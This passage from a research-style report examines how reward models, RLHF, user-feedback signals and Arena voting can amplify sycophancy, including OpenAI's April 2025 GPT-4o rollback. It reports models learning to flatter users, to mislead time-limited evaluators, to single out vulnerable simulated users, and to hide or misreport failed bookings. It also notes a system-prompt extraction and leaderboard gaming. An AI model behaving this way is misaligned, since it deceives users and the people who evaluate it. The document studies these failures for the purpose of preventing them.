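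This protection is limited. In the table, strong optimisation can still raise a model's rate of endorsement from 1% to 36%. The relevant p is also the rate at which the model endorses the belief after the user has expressed it. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer when asked directly, but changed its answer when the user expressed doubt.

The average rewards determine the direction of the change at low β, but a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can matter more at high β. Suppose every agreeing answer receives a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections receive 0 and the tenth receives 3 because its explanation is unusually good. Agreement has an average reward of 1, against 0.3 for corrections, and at β = 0.5 its share of answers rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 its share falls to 7%, because the best corrections now receive most of the weight. A few very persuasive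 false answers could instead increase agreement.

A vendor can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For each answer, let A be 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. Selection changes the agreement rate by N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), so a larger N gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a base rate of 30% would rise to 51% with two answers and 76% with four. If every correction outscored every agreeing answer, the rate would fall to 0.8% with four.

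These formulas assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, but in practice reward models learn from limited comparisons and training only approximates the ideal solution. The example values of β do not correspond to settings in any commercial product.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took questions from SycophancyEval in which the user suggested an answer or doubted the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

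The researchers then tested whether this difference predicted the effect of best-of-N selection on answers from a separate model. As N increased, sycophancy rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The direction of these effects supports the theory, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The instruction to support the user may have made the responses more encouraging in style, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Not every user in the test was clearly wrong. One sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and one of the listed templates suggests the correct answer. If the researchers counted prompts that suggested the correct answer, some of the responses that agreed with the user were right and deserved their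 higher scores.

A stricter test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They used questions on knowledge and reasoning, and kept only those on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score when the user expressed no view. Then they added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the reward model favoured the suggested answer:

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
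|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

All five reward models often favoured a wrong answer over one they had previously scored higher. The paper's text puts all the rates above 24%, which slightly overstates the best model's rate. It also describes the four newer models as substantially better than the older DeBERTa, but the AllenAI model's rate for wrong suggestions was only five percentage points lower than DeBERTa's.

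Some of these reversals may have causes other than sycophancy. DeBERTa had scored the correct option highest on every question in its set, but when the user suggested that option, DeBERTa scored it highest only 60.2% of the time. A preference for agreement cannot explain that drop, and the researchers do not describe a neutral control. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for AllenAI's model, which almost always favoured a correct suggestion and also favoured most of the wrong ones.

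All the reward models in both studies are public. Vendors may use larger ones trained on private data, so these rates are not estimates for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### What the preference data reward

The theory requires raters to favour agreement with false beliefs. The evidence that they do is mixed.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

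Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the strongest. With the other features held equal, a single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Even a small bias towards agreement could matter after strong optimisation. If raters chose the agreeing response 56% of the time, agreement would receive about 0.24 extra units of reward. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 35% of the time at β = 1 and 53% at β = 4, where β is the strength of optimisation. But Sharma and colleagues' data included users who were right, so their analysis does not show that raters had this bias towards false beliefs.

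The researchers also studied how optimising against the Claude 2 reward model affected sycophancy, and found mixed results. When the reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to follow a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. Both behaviours fell further when the same reward model was prompted to value truth. During reinforcement learning, however, the AI repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards what users liked. These results are consistent with the theory, because the reward can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

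Bhattacharjee and colleagues revised this account in October 2026 by separating valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets: the same Anthropic data, Arena votes, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three, the chosen and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, it was 14.5 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

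On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points among Arena voters and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, a slight preference for less agreeable answers. The Arena result fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, since Arena voters do that. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the result supports the conjecture only weakly.

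Appropriate agreement in the data could still cause sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are correct, raters will rightly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it by training reward models on the three datasets.

Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily remove the bias. In one experiment, researchers had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one small Llama model with an AI judge that followed these instructions, and another with a judge whose instructions favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values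 agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related problem with AI judgements based on written principles. Google's Gemma model produced preferences using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a reward model learned from them. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

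### When raters cannot easily check the work

Raters who aren't looking for agreement can also reward bad work because they miss the errors. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that approval from time-limited evaluators rose after RLHF, but correctness barely improved.

The evaluators also became worse at judging the answers. They approved more of the wrong answers after RLHF, even though the researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

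| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reduced effort by evaluators did not explain the change. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it. On the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

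In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on these results. They reviewed the code and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit, and that this may account for much of the original finding. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

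In the same article, they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence for the broader concern that approval can rise along with misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The paper does not replicate Wen and colleagues' comparison of approval with correctness.

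### How much preference training contributes

Much of a model's sycophancy may be present before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues had seen sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences* examined three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The models' developers had published versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could test every stage on three sycophancy benchmarks.

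Just before preference training, the models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned from example conversations. Their sycophancy scores at that point were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training, while Tülu 3's rate rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. But on factual questions, Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers 50.9% of the time before preference training and 45.1% after. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

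The researchers also looked for a pattern associated with sycophancy in each model's internal activity. In all three models, the answers that raters preferred matched this pattern more strongly on average than the ones they rejected, so the preference data did favour sycophancy. But the supervised examples matched the pattern about as strongly, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

This evidence weighs against the common claim that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. It is compatible with the amplification theory, which describes how training changes an existing rate of sycophancy but not where that rate came from. A model that already agrees most of the time also has little room to become more agreeable.

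The result may not hold for commercial systems. All three models learned directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Many of their supervised examples also came from larger models that had undergone preference training, so human preferences may have contributed indirectly.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The corrected reward is r − λA, and the size of the penalty is

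λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 1, which cancels the extra unit for agreement and brings the rate at which the model endorses the false belief from 54% back to 30%. The researchers proved that, among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, this correction gives the one closest to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. The remaining 30% persists because the correction only prevents training from making sycophancy worse.

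In theory, the penalty does no harm when the user is right, because it applies only to agreement with false beliefs. But the vendor would have to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, even when it is only implied. A vendor that could not tell true beliefs from false ones might penalise all agreement. Suppose a user is right, the base model agrees 80% of the time, and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. At β = 1, ordinary training would raise the agreement rate to 92%. A penalty of one unit would keep it at 80%, and a penalty of two would reduce it to 60%, so the model would wrongly contradict the user more often than before training.

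Fein and colleagues encountered this trade-off when they tried a different remedy, removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that encoded agreement with the user. A similar method reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, but when they targeted agreement, they could not reduce support for wrong answers without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other problems.

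Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reported in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. *From Constitutions to Control* also found that a larger penalty on sycophancy narrowed the gap between a model's ratings of the same text when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. This worked for three models and for kinds of text absent from training. But the test can't show whether the penalty also makes a model reject users who are right, because a user's taste is not evidence of a text's quality.

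The penalty could also make other biases worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect optimisation pressure to another. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which sycophancy and excessive length were closely linked inside a reward model, and training a model to exploit either one increased both. A vendor that penalised agreement would therefore need to check whether answers had become longer or more overconfident, and whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

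## User feedback and product tests: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update had done well in product tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days for being too sycophantic. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

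The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem with the model's behaviour was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

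A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and the new one an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but the company still replaced the model, which suggests that much of the problem came from training.

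### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI usually builds an update from many small changes to training, which it tests separately and then combines. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI gave an early assessment that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

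Suppose the existing rewards score an honest correction one unit above a flattering answer, and each of three changes cuts that margin by 0.4. Any one change leaves the correction 0.6 ahead, but all three together put flattery 0.2 ahead. Optimisation can then amplify that advantage. OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights, so outsiders can't tell how much users' feedback clicks contributed. The company said that memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

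It isn't clear how new this use of feedback was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, after collecting the clicks for years, appeared to be training on them for the first time. But OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such clicks as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. It attributes the update's problems to too much attention to short-term feedback.

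Later reporting suggests that a different kind of user feedback had already shaped GPT-4o. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. The blogger ziyunli, in a post with the same title, quotes further passages in which unnamed people involved in training describe "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using it because users liked the results, although some staff had warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

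### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI did test the combined model before release, but none of its checks measured sycophancy directly.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but a model can solve equations correctly and still flatter its users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Suitable tests existed elsewhere, including one that Anthropic had developed in 2022 and SycophancyEval, which Sharma and colleagues had published in 2023. However, SycophancyEval's feedback test does not detect uniform flattery.

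The safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users rather than on cases such as a sincere user with a bad business plan. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had just added those clicks to the training reward, so this check was not independent of training. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

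Only the expert testers noticed anything, and some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI says that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company trusted favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. He may be right, but such a vague impression is hard to act on, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well.

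OpenAI may have been able to detect the behaviour while people were using ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, believes the company's own classifiers could have flagged ChatGPT's excessive agreement with a user named Brooks as it was happening.

### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously. In their account, engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, and a version known internally as HH won. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language.

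This matches OpenAI's post-mortem in outline. In both accounts, the A/B results were favourable, in-house testers had misgivings, the company had no release test for sycophancy, and managers launched the update anyway. The accounts differ on several details:

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B results | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily (four unnamed employees) |
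| Testers' objection | Some felt the model was slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | The team said HH felt off (one unnamed member) and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy (three unnamed employees) |
| Cause | Several changes in combination, including the reward for clicks | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked (no source given) |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic (based on a public post by chief executive Sam Altman) |

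The most serious conflict between the two accounts concerns the testers. If they were discussing sycophancy by name before the release, OpenAI's managers had a much clearer warning than the post-mortem suggests. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of formal testing, but OpenAI's would then be misleading.

The claim about return rates is plausible. OpenAI lists patterns of use among the measures in its A/B tests, and a spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, a controversial step at the time. This evidence does not establish that return rates decided the choice of HH, though internal records might. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed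 OpenAI for documents on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The rollback removed the worst version, but probably not the underlying tendency. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries take to include GG, the restored version. They report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

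In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

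A growth target is not evidence that OpenAI planned to bring back flattery, but the company had not given up on user feedback. In a memo that December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, which had significantly increased daily use.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

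Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which describes experiments in training a model directly on feedback from simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations, and other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

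| Setting | What led users to rate the model well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

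The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in most of these settings. Harmful behaviour nevertheless appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Each user came with background notes, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when the minority made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same in versions where the notes did not call these users gullible.

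In a simplified case, 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and 2 vulnerable users prefer encouragement. A model that gave everyone sound advice would please 98 of them, while one that could tell the groups apart and give each what it prefers would please all 100. Training on ratings therefore favours telling the groups apart, even when the vulnerable group is very small.

This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and standard benchmarks didn't detect it either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

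In another attempt, a second AI model removed harmful conversations before training. This filtering helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Adler raised a similar concern about ChatGPT in the week of the rollback, when he told Goldman that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

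The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how vulnerable users would give ratings. It shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues said that a test on real users would be costly and might be unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators as support, but it is weaker support now that critics have found major bugs in it. The study's models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. ChatGPT's memory, which the April update changed, could supply the kind of background notes used in the study, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users in this way.

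### Feedback from real users

Meta later trained a model on feedback from real users of its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts:

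| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to say goodbye because users often sent a heart at the end of a conversation. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The trained versions were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is nearly the opposite of how HH behaved, which reportedly tried to keep conversations going. What a model learns from users depends heavily on which user actions the vendor uses as a reward signal.

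The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that gain had the largest drop in helpfulness, and its safety score fell too. The smaller gain of 9.7% could be due to chance. The researchers treated a million messages per version as independent, although many came from the same people, and the result was still only just statistically significant.

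Han and colleagues' experiment shows that training on real users' approval can raise approval while lowering another measure of quality. They did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment does not replicate Williams and colleagues' findings. Their reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

### What immediate ratings leave out

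Very few answers receive a rating. At Meta, about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the 28% gain was roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward based on them mostly reflects those uses. Drawing on a survey of ChatGPT users, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) concluded in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage simple, frequent comments on performance.

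Ratings also come too early to reflect many harms. A user who receives warm encouragement to leave a job may click thumbs-up immediately and regret the decision six months later. By then, the developer may already have used that rating to train the next model.

People who stop using a product also stop rating it, which can make a worse product look better. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, an approval rate of 70%. After an update, 200 users leave in annoyance, and 640 of the remaining 800 are satisfied. Approval has risen to 80%, although there are 60 fewer satisfied users.

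Counting how many of the original 1,000 return would reveal those departures, which clicks do not. But compulsive use also raises return rates. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a vendor that judged an update by return rates would count these users among its best results.

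Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three unnamed employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers treated this as evidence that hearts reflect long-term satisfaction, but the association is only between two measures of engagement.

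After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. To measure that properly, it would need to follow everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, and ask them months later how the advice had turned out. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so it would have replaced the model at least twice before getting the results of a six-month study.

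## Public leaderboards decided by votes

Arena is the best-known public leaderboard for chat models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers, and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the rankings.

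A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, the same one that many reward models use, to all the votes at once. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win this share of the votes between them:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of its matchups against the lower-rated model. Ratings account for opponents' strength, so Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

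Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Vendors' spending also suggests that the votes matter to them. Arena has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. None of these figures measures how many customers a higher rank brings. Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest even if it doesn't affect the ratings.

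### Tuning a model for the voters

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the leaderboard listed a different version from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena described the listed version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected of vendors. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

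More votes would not have corrected the first ranking, because voters may really have preferred the customised model. But developers who chose a model by its rank could not get the version that had earned that rank. Later evidence suggests that the ordinary Maverick had limited appeal. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' tastes from 115,396 Arena battles and simulated a service that gave each user the most suitable of ten models' answers. The service chose Maverick's answer 1.3% of the time, less often than any other model's.

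A vendor can also train on the prompts that Arena's visitors write. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

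LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result is not reliable evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. ArenaHard scores generally correlate closely with Arena ratings across models, but that correlation could weaken once a vendor trains a model on similar prompts. The size of any gain on the real leaderboard is therefore unknown.

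### Publishing the best of many scores

A vendor can raise its rank without tuning anything by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. This is best-of-N selection, with scores from voters instead of a reward model. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in battles sampled between January and March 2025. Meta tested all 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. Arena did not require vendors to publish the scores of variants they abandoned.

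If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors were normally distributed, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value.

The number of votes determines how many points that is. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, which is about 11 rating points. The best of 27 scores would then be about 22 points too high. The same calculation gives these average gains for other cases:

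| Identical variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but many models have similar ratings, so a small gain can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. However, a vendor that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

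The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that such results depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. For 10 variants to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena's estimate of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes is close to the 14 in the table and is more credible for variants of similar quality.

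If the variants do differ, a vendor that selects among them can also find one that voters like better. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to noise alone. LMArena argues that helping vendors find their best models is good, which is true provided that what voters prefer is also better for the model's eventual users.

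New votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 22 points too high, another 1,000 unselected votes would cut the error to about 11 points, and 9,000 more instead of 1,000 would cut it to about 2. By then, the vendor may already have advertised the higher score at launch.

Singh and colleagues also say that Arena told only some vendors about private testing, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any vendor could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Even under equal rules, a large company can afford to develop more variants than a university.

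### What voters reward

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on Arena. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers blind. Of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72%. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

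These percentages don't show that voters like padding, since voters may have had good reason to want longer answers. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer was 473 characters long, and 21% of its answers were under 150 characters. Fradkin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and accuracy by having an AI judge score each answer's accuracy out of 10. Accuracy mattered most overall, mainly because voters avoided bad answers. With other features equal, an average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but one scored 10 over one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win in 60% of cases.

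Votes on mathematics questions can be checked more directly, because many of the questions have a definite answer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 2,143 mathematics questions from Arena on which two AI judges agreed about the correctness of both answers. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Otherwise they chose the wrong one or no winner, often on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations.

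Jung and colleagues also found that voters picked a winner 56% of the time when both answers were right. Some of those voters may have preferred a clearer explanation. On simple greetings such as "hi there", voters picked a winner 79% of the time. A good reason for those votes is harder to find, because the two replies often differed very little.

The choice of prompts affects the ranking too. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company choosing a model for that work by overall rank could easily overlook them.

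### Style control

Arena adjusts for some of these preferences with style control, which has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. It considers four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The model becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(10) × (R₁ − R₂)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, calculated as (f₁ − f₂)/(f₁ + f₂) and then divided by its typical spread. For answers of 600 and 200 tokens (short pieces of text), the length difference is 0.5 before dividing by the spread. The weights γ show how strongly each feature affects votes, and Arena estimates them together with the ratings.

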